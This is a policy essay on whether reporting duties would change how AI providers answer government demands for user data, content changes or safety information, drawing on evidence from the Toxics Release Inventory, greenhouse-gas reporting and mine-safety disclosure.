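# Do disclosure-only duties change how AI providers respond to government demands?

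## Government demands on AI providers and what a reporting duty could change

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and lets other people use it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Police may want a provider to hand over a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, a ministry may want it to stop the chatbot from answering certain questions, and a regulator may want to know how it tests for danger. A "government demand" is any such request or order from a state body, whether it is backed by a court or an agency or is only a phone call from an official.

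A disclosure-only duty is a legal duty to record, report or publish something, with no rule about the conduct reported. For government demands, such a duty would make a provider report the demands it received and how it responded, but would leave it as free to comply as before. The hope is that companies will behave differently when others can see what they do, though they may carry on as usual and point to the report. The effect depends largely on the provider's discretion, meaning its lawful room to refuse, narrow or contest a demand, because a provider without that room can only comply and report that it did.

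### What governments ask for

The most familiar government demands are for user data. In the United States, police, prosecutors and agencies at every level of government can make them, mostly under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. A subpoena is a written command to produce records, which a grand jury, a prosecutor or an agency with the right powers can usually issue without a judge's approval. To get a court order here, the government must offer a judge specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. To get a search warrant, it must show a judge probable cause, which is a stronger showing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In an emergency request, officials ask the provider to hand over data at once, without any of these documents, because someone may die or suffer serious injury. Officials can also ask for data informally, but such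 a request has no legal force.

The legal instrument the government needs depends on whether it wants content (what a user wrote or received) or non-content (account details such as a name and email address). Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment. With a court order it can also obtain other account records, and with a warrant it can obtain all of these and the contents of messages. The statute still lets the government obtain some stored contents with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer, but technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant since *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision about email.

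Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots, so it is unclear whether a prompt counts as content. Most lawyers who have looked at the question think it does. An article on the legal site Lawfare lists AI prompts alongside emails and search queries, and *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) extends the point to the model's answers. Federal practice also supports this view. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Pfefferkorn concedes that the Homeland Security agent may just have pasted in the usual template.

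A provider has little discretion when it receives a valid warrant. It can check the paperwork, and it can promptly ask the court to quash or narrow an order that is unusually voluminous or burdensome. The Act also shields a provider from lawsuits when it hands over data in line with the legal process, which makes compliance the safe choice. But a provider can't hand over someone's chats just because an official informally asks for them, since the adjacent section of the Act, reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, bars providers from knowingly divulging the contents of stored messages outside a list of exceptions. Providers have more discretion in emergencies. Under the policy OpenAI (2026) put into effect on 1 January, the company evaluates emergency requests case by case, and officials must explain why they have no time to get legal process.

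Some of a provider's most important choices come before any demand arrives. A government can obtain only what the company has kept and can link to a user, as Abdalla's *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports from a discussion among technology companies, academics and rights groups. For example, Google received geofence warrants, which ask for the identity of everyone whose phone was in a given area at a given time. Pfefferkorn recounts that once Google started complying, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US, until it changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. The Supreme Court has since held in *United States v. Chatrie* that such a warrant is a search under the Fourth Amendment (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The chatbot equivalent of a geofence warrant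 would be a demand to name everyone who typed a certain prompt.

Demands to change what a model says or does, or who can have it, come from a wider range of government actors. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts government influence into binding rules, non-binding standards, investment, purchasing, and informal pressure. A demand on a provider can arrive by any of these routes, and the provider's discretion varies with the route. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut off access to both, as Masnick (2026) recounts. A company facing a binding control like this must obey or go to court. When a government customer wants different terms, as the Pentagon did from Anthropic, the company can refuse and lose the business. Providers have the most discretion when they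 face jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a company to change what it publishes, allows or builds. Under its policy, OpenAI asks officials who want content removed to write from an official email address and explain the legal basis, then decides whether and how far to comply.

That discretion could shrink under two proposals in Congress. Senate negotiators want to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle or shut them down. A company that has those means would have one less reason to refuse when an official asks it to use them.

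Governments also demand information about the company's own safety. In the US these demands come mainly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and Congress. The law-firm note *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) describes an FTC inquiry under section 6(b), a power to make companies answer questions about their business, and a warning letter from 42 attorneys general about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. The note advises companies to expect subpoenas and civil investigative demands, which are agency orders for documents and answers before any lawsuit. A company can negotiate the scope of such an order or challenge it in court, and it can lawfully ignore a letter, at some risk. Regulators also often don't know what to ask for, which gives the company an advantage it lacks when police ask about a named account. Incident laws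 try to close that gap by requiring developers to report serious failures without being asked. These laws work as standing demands for safety information, so a disclosure duty can itself be a government demand.

### Four duties under one name

"Transparency about government demands" can mean at least four different duties, and a provider can do any one of them without the others.

| Duty | Who learns of the demand | Position of AI providers in the US |
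|---|---|---|
| Keep a log | Company staff, and a court or auditor that asks | No general federal duty |
| Report to an authority | A regulator or legislature | No general federal duty |
| Publish | Everyone | Voluntary, with legal limits on national-security figures |
| Tell the affected user | The person whose data the government wants | Voluntary for the provider; a gag order can forbid it |

The evidence for the second and third rows of that last column is good but incomplete. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted statute on 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing sexually exploitative images without consent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House by mid-September and none had reached the floor. State law is harder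 to rule out, though the best-known state reporting rules for AI cover a developer's own incidents, not the demands it receives.

The Stored Communications Act sometimes requires the government, rather than the provider, to tell users about demands for their data. Officials must notify the customer when they use a subpoena or court order to get contents, although they can delay the notice. They need not notify anyone when they obtain account records. OpenAI's promise to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional, is therefore company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish transparency reports that count government demands and their outcomes, which federal law does not require. The EFF, a digital rights group, has asked AI companies to commit to both practices and to fight bulk orders for user data in court.

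The most developed proposal in Congress would put the logging duty on federal agencies instead of AI providers. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced in June, would make them record their communications with AI providers, broadcasters and online platforms about what those services say or carry. Agencies would send the records to a White House office's portal at least every 120 days, and the office would publish a summary of each one, including any request to alter or remove what an AI system generates. The bill exempts classified material, lawful investigations, warrants, and an agency's directions about its own official use of a system, so it would probably miss many of the demands above, including most demands for user data.

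The bill would also let people sue over coercion, which has drawn the sharper objection. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell argued an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment, because no federal AI standard supports the request. Cruz disagreed. Cantwell's example seems unlikely to qualify under the bill as introduced, since a request must carry at least an implied threat to count as coercion. The logging rule is broader and would cover the uranium request even without a threat, unless an exclusion applied. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended bill 18–10 on 16 September 2026, which still left it well short of enactment.

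### How disclosure could change a decision

The most obvious way disclosure could influence providers is through their customers. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Defense Department over issues including mass surveillance of Americans. But that was a single episode with heavy news coverage, and a row in a half-yearly table is unlikely to prompt the same reaction. Investors might care too, but it's unclear whether they would favor resisting demands or complying. Some may fear that foreign customers will leave if a company gives data to the US government, while others may fear government retaliation if it refuses.

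Reporters and campaigners need something to count, so the EFF wants bulk orders listed separately. A single total would hide one order that covers thousands of people. Courts and legislators need evidence, which they rarely have for informal pressure. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026), says a user who sues over censorship has trouble because the government's messages to the company are secret and the company, "reluctant to accuse the government," claims that it acted independently. A record made at the time would make that claim harder to sustain.

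Finally, a reporting duty could change how the company's own managers see government demands. A legal team may receive requests one at a time, each of which looks reasonable. Someone who has to add them up may notice for the first time that one agency sends half of them, or that the company never refuses. Managers need only a log to see this, but customers and campaigners need the company to publish the information, and a user who wants to contest a demand needs notice before the company hands over the data.

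Supporters of disclosure often expect more than any single route can deliver. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in support of a bill on how developers train and test models. He says that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top". His prediction assumes that outsiders can compare companies and will reward the better ones.

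The argument against disclosure-only duties is that publishing a practice makes it seem acceptable and lowers the pressure to change it, an effect called legitimation. Suppose a provider reports every six months that it handed over data in four out of five cases, always under valid legal process. The first report may make news. By the sixth, the provider still answers demands exactly as it did before, but readers have come to see handing over data as normal for AI companies, and the press office can refer reporters to the published figures. The staff who compile those figures may well feel that they have done their part.

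A small model shows how these two forces meet. It is an illustration, and the numbers have no data behind them. Take a provider that has discretion over a demand. Let C be the cost of refusing, which might include legal fees, a lost contract or an angry agency. Let L be the loss if compliance becomes known, and p the chance that it does. The provider refuses when

p × L > C

Suppose L is $10 million and, without any duty, p is 0.05. The expected loss from complying is then $0.5 million, so the provider refuses only demands that cost less than that to resist. If a publication duty raises p to 0.4, the threshold rises to $4 million. The duty changes the provider's decision only when C is between $0.5 million and $4 million, because the provider already refused demands that cost less to resist and still complies with those that cost more.

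If publication also cuts L to $1 million through legitimation, the threshold falls to $0.4 million, below where it started. The provider now complies with a demand that would cost $450,000 to resist, which it refused before the duty. The duty backfires whenever L shrinks by a larger factor than p grows. Here p grew eightfold, so the break-even value of L is $1.25 million.

The model leaves out any reward for a refusal that becomes public, such as those Claude downloads, and including one would raise the threshold. Under the model, a reporting duty is unlikely to change how providers respond to warrants, because defying a warrant can bring contempt of court, which makes C so large that no plausible p × L will reach it.

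### Finding out whether a duty worked

Suppose a law requires some providers to report the government demands they receive, and their disclosure rate, the share of demands after which they hand over some data, drops from 80% to 60%. The law may have caused the drop, but so could a court ruling that made warrants harder to get, or sloppier requests from police. A comparison group of similar firms that the duty doesn't cover helps separate these causes by showing roughly what would have happened without the law. If the comparison firms' rate fell from 80% to 70% over the same period, the estimated effect of the duty is a drop of 10 percentage points, not 20. This method assumes that both groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the duty did not also change the comparison firms' behaviour.

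A more basic obstacle with government demands is that firms outside the duty may publish nothing, so researchers often can't see their disclosure rate. The numbers are also small. Anthropic counted two content requests and twenty non-content requests in the second half of 2025, so a few unusual cases could swing the rate. A fall in reported demands can also result from shifting, where the conduct moves to a place, form or affiliate that the duty does not cover. For example, an official can telephone if only written orders count.

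### When the government is on both sides

Much of the optimism about disclosure comes from pollution reporting. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, US factories report their chemical releases to an environmental agency, which publishes the figures. That agency did not request the pollution and has no reason to want more of it. But a government body that makes demands of AI providers may also write the reporting rule, receive the reports and punish providers that refuse.

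The US government already limits how precisely companies can report its national-security demands. OpenAI's *Government Requests for User Data* leaves these demands out of its main table because companies must report them separately and only in broad ranges.

The power to punish matters even more because it lets the government set C in the model. An agency that expects publicity can threaten a larger penalty, and a provider that honestly reports a demand may be punished for reporting it as well as for refusing. The JAWBONE Act seems designed to address this risk. Its portal would let providers file complaints about coercion "without retaliation by the Federal Government", but the portal section attaches no penalty to retaliation, and a provider would have to argue that the retaliation was itself coercion. The White House office that runs the portal could also redact its public summaries on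 grounds allowed by the Freedom of Information Act.

But a government is made up of many bodies with different interests. The bill would give the full, unredacted record to the leaders of both parties on two congressional committees at least once a year, and each agency's inspector general would audit whether the agency had logged what it should. A duty to report demands probably has the best chance of working when the report goes to someone who neither made the demand nor answers to those who did.

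## The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a serious chemical release. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) recounts that the accidents strengthened the claim that people had a right to know which dangerous chemicals nearby factories handled. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, and one section created the Toxics Release Inventory.

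The inventory is almost purely a disclosure-only duty. It originally covered manufacturing plants that had at least ten full-time employees and handled more than a threshold amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds if the plant makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way. By 1 July each year, the plant files a form for each chemical stating how much it released into air, water and ground the year before, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. A plant that failed to report risked a fine of $27,500 per violation per day, and the agency fined 683 facilities in the first five years. But the law required only truthful reporting and did not limit how much a plant could release. The EPA has since applied the same approach to greenhouse gases.

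Bui and Mayer report in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* that reported releases fell 43% nationally between 1988 and 1999. The EPA wrote in 2002 that the results "speak loudly for themselves". Kraft, Abel and Stephan quoted that claim with some doubt in a paper for EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Their doubt was reasonable, because the 43% fall is much weaker evidence that disclosure reduced releases than it looks.

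### What else could explain the fall

No one tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so researchers can't tell whether they were already falling. Researchers often discard the 1987 figures as well, because the first year's reports were unreliable. Plants outside the inventory don't publish their releases, so there is no ready comparison group.

*What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior from the TRI* (Bui, 2012) lists several other rules that were changing at the same time and overlapped with the inventory. The Clean Air Act, which Congress tightened in 1990, and the Clean Water Act covered many of the same chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, phased out a group of listed chemicals by 1996. The EPA also ran a voluntary program called 33/50, which invited more than 6,000 companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992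 and by half by 1995. This program is hard to classify. It used the inventory to set its targets, so its cuts are partly an effect of disclosure, but companies were also responding to the pledges they had made to their regulator.

Changes in output also matter, because a plant that makes less usually releases less. The reporting rules changed too. The EPA added nearly 300 chemicals in 1995, brought in new industries in 1998, and lowered the thresholds for some long-lasting chemicals in 2000. Researchers can account for additions by studying only the chemicals and industries that were covered throughout, as Currie and Schmieder do. They can do much less about unlisted chemicals. The list covers under 1% of the roughly 75,000 substances registered with the EPA, and a plant that replaces a listed solvent with an unlisted one reports lower releases even if the risk to people living nearby doesn't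 fall.

Oil refineries are a useful test because over 90% of their input is crude oil, which leaves little scope for such swaps. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, linked refineries' inventory reports to confidential Census records of each plant's purchases and sales. Total refinery output rose between 1987 and 1995, and the product mix shifted toward gasoline and jet fuel, which are associated with higher releases. Refineries also used more of the main toxic inputs in 1992 than in 1987. Their reported toxic releases still fell. Bui concluded that refineries had actually become cleaner, with a small loss of productivity, but this finding doesn't explain why they did so.

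### Reductions on paper

Many plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimating method can lower the reported figure without lowering emissions. The Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants to find out how often this happened and published the survey as *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998). According to Currie and Schmieder, the survey found that among plants with large changes, shifts in operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions. This suggests that most of those reductions were real, but the 90% figure combines plants that installed better equipment with plants that lost orders.

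Reporting thresholds can also create reductions that exist only on paper. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,500 the next. It no longer has to report the solvent, so its releases disappear from the public record even though it may be emitting nearly as much. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts. If that upper estimate held for the whole country, which nobody has shown, the 43% national fall would shrink to about 26%. Bennear also found that ignoring the thresholds could put a plant in the wrong quarter of the performance rankings up to 45% of the time, which is a serious problem if the aim is to shame the worst performers.

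The EPA's air monitors offer a check that doesn't depend on the plants. de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with the concentrations those monitors measured, and found that large reported drops were not always matched by similar drops in the air. They also looked at first digits. In many naturally varying sets of numbers, the share that begins with the digit d is close to

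log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This pattern, called Benford's law, tends to break down when people invent or massage figures. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably misreporting both. Regulators watched these two chemicals closely, which gave plants a reason to understate them. The problem may not have been permanent, since Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found better lead figures later on.

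An auditor could compare a provider's own report of informal government demands with the agency logs proposed in the JAWBONE Act, much as air monitor readings can be compared with a plant's reported emissions.

### Investors, newspapers and neighbors

The best-known evidence that disclosure itself changed behavior comes from the stock market. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the EPA's first release of the figures in June 1989. Newspapers were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. Reporting companies' share prices also fell further than the day's market movements would predict, and the average company lost $4.1 million in stock value. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest price falls later cut emissions more than others in their industries.

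These results are consistent with investors punishing dirty companies and managers responding. But the companies whose figures shocked investors may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, so they might have cut more anyway. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, held that the inventory had clearly made companies improve but that nobody fully understood how. He pointed to studies of other environmental news, such as spills and prosecutions, in which share prices seemed to fall only by the expected fines and clean-up costs, with no further drop for a damaged reputation.

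Bui found a statistical problem with the price falls themselves. Both earlier studies treated each company's price movement as a separate piece of evidence, but the EPA released every company's figures on the same day. Anything else that moved those shares that day would have moved many of them together. If N companies' unexplained price movements have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with one another, the standard error of their average is

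σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

Take 50 companies and a σ of 2%. With no correlation the standard error is about 0.3%, but with a correlation of only 0.2 it is about 0.9%. In Bui's data, reporting oil companies lost an average of 0.7% on the first release day. That looks like a clear reaction with a standard error of 0.3% and like noise with one of 0.9%. (The correlation of 0.2 is for illustration.)

To get around the problem, Bui treated all the reporting oil companies as a single portfolio. Its returns differed significantly from those expected given the market's overall returns on only four of the 50 trading days around the announcements, twice upward and twice downward. Chance alone would produce two or three such days, and oil companies that did not report to the inventory also had four. Bui tested only one industry, so investors may still have reacted in others. But Hamilton's $4.1 million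 figure is now weak evidence for a theory of how disclosure works.

In Massachusetts, there was little sign that neighbors applied pressure where investors didn't. Bui and Mayer tracked repeat house sales there and found that neither the first figures nor later reductions significantly affected local prices. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a price rise of more than 0.5% even where releases fell a lot. Releases also fell no faster in places better able to organize against a polluter. Sanders, however, found that data added later did change what households believed about local pollution.

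Kraft, Abel and Stephan examined 11,353 facilities across the country between 1991 and 1997. In states with more conservation group members, more facilities cut releases for each one that increased them. This is consistent with local pressure, but those states may also pass stricter laws, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of pressure on companies from those of pressure on legislators.

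The effect of disclosure probably depends heavily on whether anyone notices the figures. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. So even when the figures are public, some companies are more likely to be exposed than others, and a small AI provider that no reporter follows could publish its figures for years without consequence.

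Disclosure may also have influenced where companies built. Census Bureau records of new factories show that, on average, counties the inventory revealed as among the dirtiest in the country gained fewer new "dirty" plants afterwards and considerably more clean ones. The effect was strongest in high-income counties and reversed in low-income ones. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from companies putting polluting plants in places less able to object. Cohen described how a company could also drop down the list of top polluters without building anything, by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier.

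### Testing the duty by extending it

The EPA cut the reporting threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, so many plants had to report these metals for the first time. This gave researchers something closer to an experiment. If reporting makes plants cleaner, the new reporters should cut lead and mercury faster than plants that already reported them. Bennear, Baker and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure*.

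In preliminary results from Bennear and colleagues, plants new to reporting mercury did not differ significantly from plants that already reported, and plants new to reporting lead often did worse. The researchers also compared lead and mercury with other chemicals at the same plants, which removes differences between plants. Lead and mercury releases again often rose relative to those of the other chemicals. For the chemicals added in 1995, they found small improvements in a couple of industries and usually nothing significant.

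This suggests that lengthening an existing report may achieve little, but it doesn't show that the original duty failed. A plant that already reported other chemicals may have made the easy changes years earlier, and the shock of 1989 could happen only once. Similarly, a law that required AI providers to add another figure to those they already publish voluntarily might do less than a law that required a company to publish for the first time.

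Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied responses to the 1995 expansion and found that smaller establishments, privately owned ones and those close to their headquarters improved faster. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Toffel and Dowell add that large establishments lagged behind small ones only where there were few other establishments nearby, and suggest that a dominant local company can resist pressure. All the establishments compared had to report, so these findings don't measure the effect of the duty itself.

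On 23 February 2026 the EPA (2026) finalized a rule adding sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, to the inventory. The inventory now covers 206 PFAS, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026). Plants had to track the chemical from 1 January 2026 and must send their first reports by 1 July 2027. Because the inventory will have no earlier figures for it, even a steep fall after 2027 would be hard to interpret.

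### Pounds and risk

The inventory measures releases in pounds, so a pound of arsenic adds as much to a plant's total as a pound of acetone. Suppose a plant releases 100,000 pounds of a mild solvent and 1,000 pounds of a metal that is a thousand times as harmful per pound. If the plant halves its solvent releases, its total falls by almost 50% but the harm falls by less than 5%. If it halves its metal releases, the harm falls by about 45% but the total falls by less than 1%. A manager who wants to report a lower total will therefore start with the solvent.

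Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, tested whether this distinction mattered in practice by comparing states that used the data differently. Some states gave the public the raw figures for their own plants. This lowered the number of pounds released but had little effect on health risk, and in some instances it was counterproductive. Other states analyzed the data and produced more refined reports, which significantly reduced health risk. Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern within companies. After the list grew, large firms cut their total emissions but did not significantly cut the most harmful ones.

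Most transparency reports on government demands still only count demands, which is like counting pounds of chemicals without considering their toxicity. A provider that hands over data in response to 80 of 100 demands could lower its disclosure rate to 60% by rejecting 20 more requests, each for a single user's name and email address. But if one of the remaining 60 demands is an order for the conversations of 5,000 people, readers can learn almost nothing about users' privacy from the lower rate. A more useful report would weight each demand by the number of people it covers and whether it includes content. It would also separate cases in which the provider had a lawful choice from those in which it had none. Any such weights would be open to argument, as toxicity scores are, but having someone else set them would at least stop the provider from choosing weights that make it look good.

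### Regulators as readers

Bui used differences in state law to compare disclosure with firmer measures. Some states added nothing to the federal inventory. Others added reporting, technical help or grants, but set no numerical goal. A third group set statewide targets for cutting toxic releases, ranging from 10% to 70%. Refineries in states that added only reporting and support were not statistically cleaner than those in states that added nothing. After a state adopted a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 fewer pounds a year per barrel of daily capacity than other refineries.

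That difference is large, since the average refinery released under 9 pounds. It was possible only because refineries in the target states started at about 53 pounds, compared with 25 to 32 elsewhere. Dirtier plants have more room to improve, so some of the gap might have closed anyway, although Bui's comparison across states adjusts for starting levels. Ordinary air-pollution rules seem to have helped too. Refineries released 2.6 pounds less in counties that had failed federal air-quality standards, where plants face stricter controls, than elsewhere. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by prompting state and local governments to regulate.

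Regulators also changed how they enforced existing rules. *Increased transparency can empower regulators to look more closely at who they regulate* (Li, 2024) found that they carried out 27% more inspections at plants that had started reporting than at plants with no duty to report. The increase was much larger at plants with worse records, but no larger in places with higher voter turnout or education, where public pressure should be strongest. Li therefore concluded that regulators were using the data to decide where to look. This effect is uncertain, because an earlier conference paper, *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities* (Li, 2019), reported that regulators significantly reduced their activities at disclosing plants. That paper counted regulatory activities under the Clean Air Act, which may not be the same as inspections, but the opposite result is still a reason for caution.

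An agency that wants users' data could also learn from a transparency report, by seeing which providers give in easily.

None of this research gives a reliable estimate of how much disclosure contributed to the 43% fall. Refineries did clean up, but tougher air rules and state targets explain a good part of that, and preliminary tests of later extensions found little or no benefit. Disclosure most likely had a modest effect, well below 43% and possibly concentrated in the first few years. The evidence that it worked through share prices or house prices is weak or mixed. There is stronger evidence that it worked through state governments, which turned the raw figures into usable information about risk and could set targets when they found the results unacceptable.

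## Other mandatory disclosure laws: power plants, mines, tap water, restaurants and oil payments

Five later disclosure laws gave researchers a ready comparison group, which the Toxics Release Inventory did not. Each law covered some firms and left out others whose conduct was still recorded.

### Power plants

Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required any facility that emits at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report its emissions to the EPA, but it does not limit them. The EPA checks the figures and puts them on an online map. About 8,000 facilities report, and they produce roughly half of the country's emissions.

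Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied power plants, because federal agencies already had emissions data for plants of every size from before 2010. Those data were public but hard to find and clean. The study therefore estimates the effect of making existing information prominent, which is different from revealing a secret. It covers 2,055 plants between 2004 and 2018, and its main equation is roughly

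log(emission rate) = a + b × covered + c × after + d × (covered × after)

with adjustments for county and year. The emission rate is pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. "Covered" is 1 for plants in the program and 0 for the rest, and "after" is 1 from 2010 onward. The number that matters is d, the change at covered plants over and above the change at the others. It came out at −0.071, a fall of about 7%, or 130 pounds per megawatt-hour. Other versions of the equation gave falls of between 4% and 10%.

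Part of the fall came from plants switching their main fuel, which covered coal and oil plants were more likely to do than uncovered ones. Natural gas became cheap in these years, which could explain the switching without disclosure. Yang and colleagues reply that cheap gas would not make a coal plant just above the threshold switch more often than a similar plant just below it.

That reply is weaker because they compared all covered plants with all uncovered ones, rather than only plants close to the threshold. At the sample's average emission rate, a plant reaches 25,000 tons when it generates about 27,000 megawatt-hours a year. The average plant in the sample generated 1.3 million, so most uncovered plants are tiny by comparison. From 2015, large coal plants also had to meet federal mercury limits that exempted the smallest generating units. The two groups had followed similar trends before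 2010, but that does little to rule out an effect from the later mercury limits. Cheap gas and the mercury limits therefore probably account for some of the 7%.

Other studies of carbon reporting have found mixed results. Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2019) compared industrial facilities in the same program with Canadian facilities and found a 7.9% fall in emissions after the figures came out. Downar and colleagues' *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* found that a British reporting rule also led to significant cuts. But Matisoff (2013) found that state-level reporting rules had no effect on power plants' emissions. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues' *Under Pressure?* (2022) found that companies in the federal program improved their carbon intensity but did not reduce their total emissions.

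Investors may have supplied some of the pressure. Emission rates fell by about 10% at covered plants owned by publicly traded companies, and by 14% where the owner was in the S&P 500 index of large companies. At other plants they fell by about 6%. When Yang and colleagues tested these differences directly, only the S&P 500 gap was statistically significant. Tomar's evidence points more to managers, who compared their facility with its peers and seemed worried about future climate laws.

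Tomar also found that measuring emissions without publishing the results did not seem to reduce them. This suggests that a law requiring AI providers only to keep a private log of government demands may not change how they respond.

### How shifting can cancel a gain

According to Yang and colleagues, companies that own power plants on both sides of the 25,000-ton threshold lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them at the plants that did not. Rates at the non-reporting plants rose by 25% to 56% relative to plants whose owners reported nothing. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, gives the range as 25% to 60%. Across all of a reporting company's plants, the average rate did not change significantly.

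Suppose a company has one large power plant and two small ones, and each plant's electricity output stays constant. The company cuts the large plant's emissions by 7% and lets the small plants' emissions rise by 25%, perhaps by burning dirtier fuel there.

| Plant | Tons before | Tons after | Must report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 100,000 | 93,000 | Yes |
| First small plant | 14,000 | 17,500 | No |
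| Second small plant | 14,000 | 17,500 | No |
| Company total | 128,000 | 128,000 | |

The EPA's map shows a 7% improvement, and the atmosphere gets none.

This example works only because the large plant emits relatively little. A 7% cut at a plant that emits a million tons is 70,000 tons. To shift that much to small plants whose emissions rise 25%, a company would need about 15 of them, since each must start below 20,000 tons to stay under the threshold. If their emissions rose 56%, it would need eight. The average company in the study owned five plants, four of which reported. So even if the percentages are right, shifting on this scale would offset only a small part of the tons cut at most large plants.

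The percentages are also uncertain. About 93% of the company-level observations come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 for comparison. The 25% estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level, though the 56% estimate is.

Muller concludes that a disclosure rule should cover as many facilities as possible. If a rule for AI providers applied only above a certain revenue or number of users, officials could take their demands to smaller companies that run the same models. They could also go to a cloud company that hosts a model and stores the conversations if the rule covered only the company that trained the model.

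The greenhouse-gas program still exists, but it may not last. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end the reporting duty for most types of facility and to suspend the remaining oil and gas reporting until reporting year 2034. The proposal would remove 46 categories of facility, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). That fact sheet also announced that the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions would move from 31 March to 30 October 2026. In October the agency postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, while it considered comments on the proposal (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026). At the start of December 2026 the duty was still law, but no facility had yet had to file figures for any year after 2024. If EPA does end the duty, researchers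 could run the power-plant test in reverse and see whether emission rates go back up, provided the Energy Department keeps collecting fuel data.

### Mine safety records

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law with a section on mine safety. It required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to list each mine's serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to file a notice within four business days whenever an inspector found an imminent danger at one of their mines.

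The federal mine safety agency already posted the same records on its website, so any effect of the new rule must have come from where the information appeared. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. After the rule, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines with SEC-filing owners, relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%.

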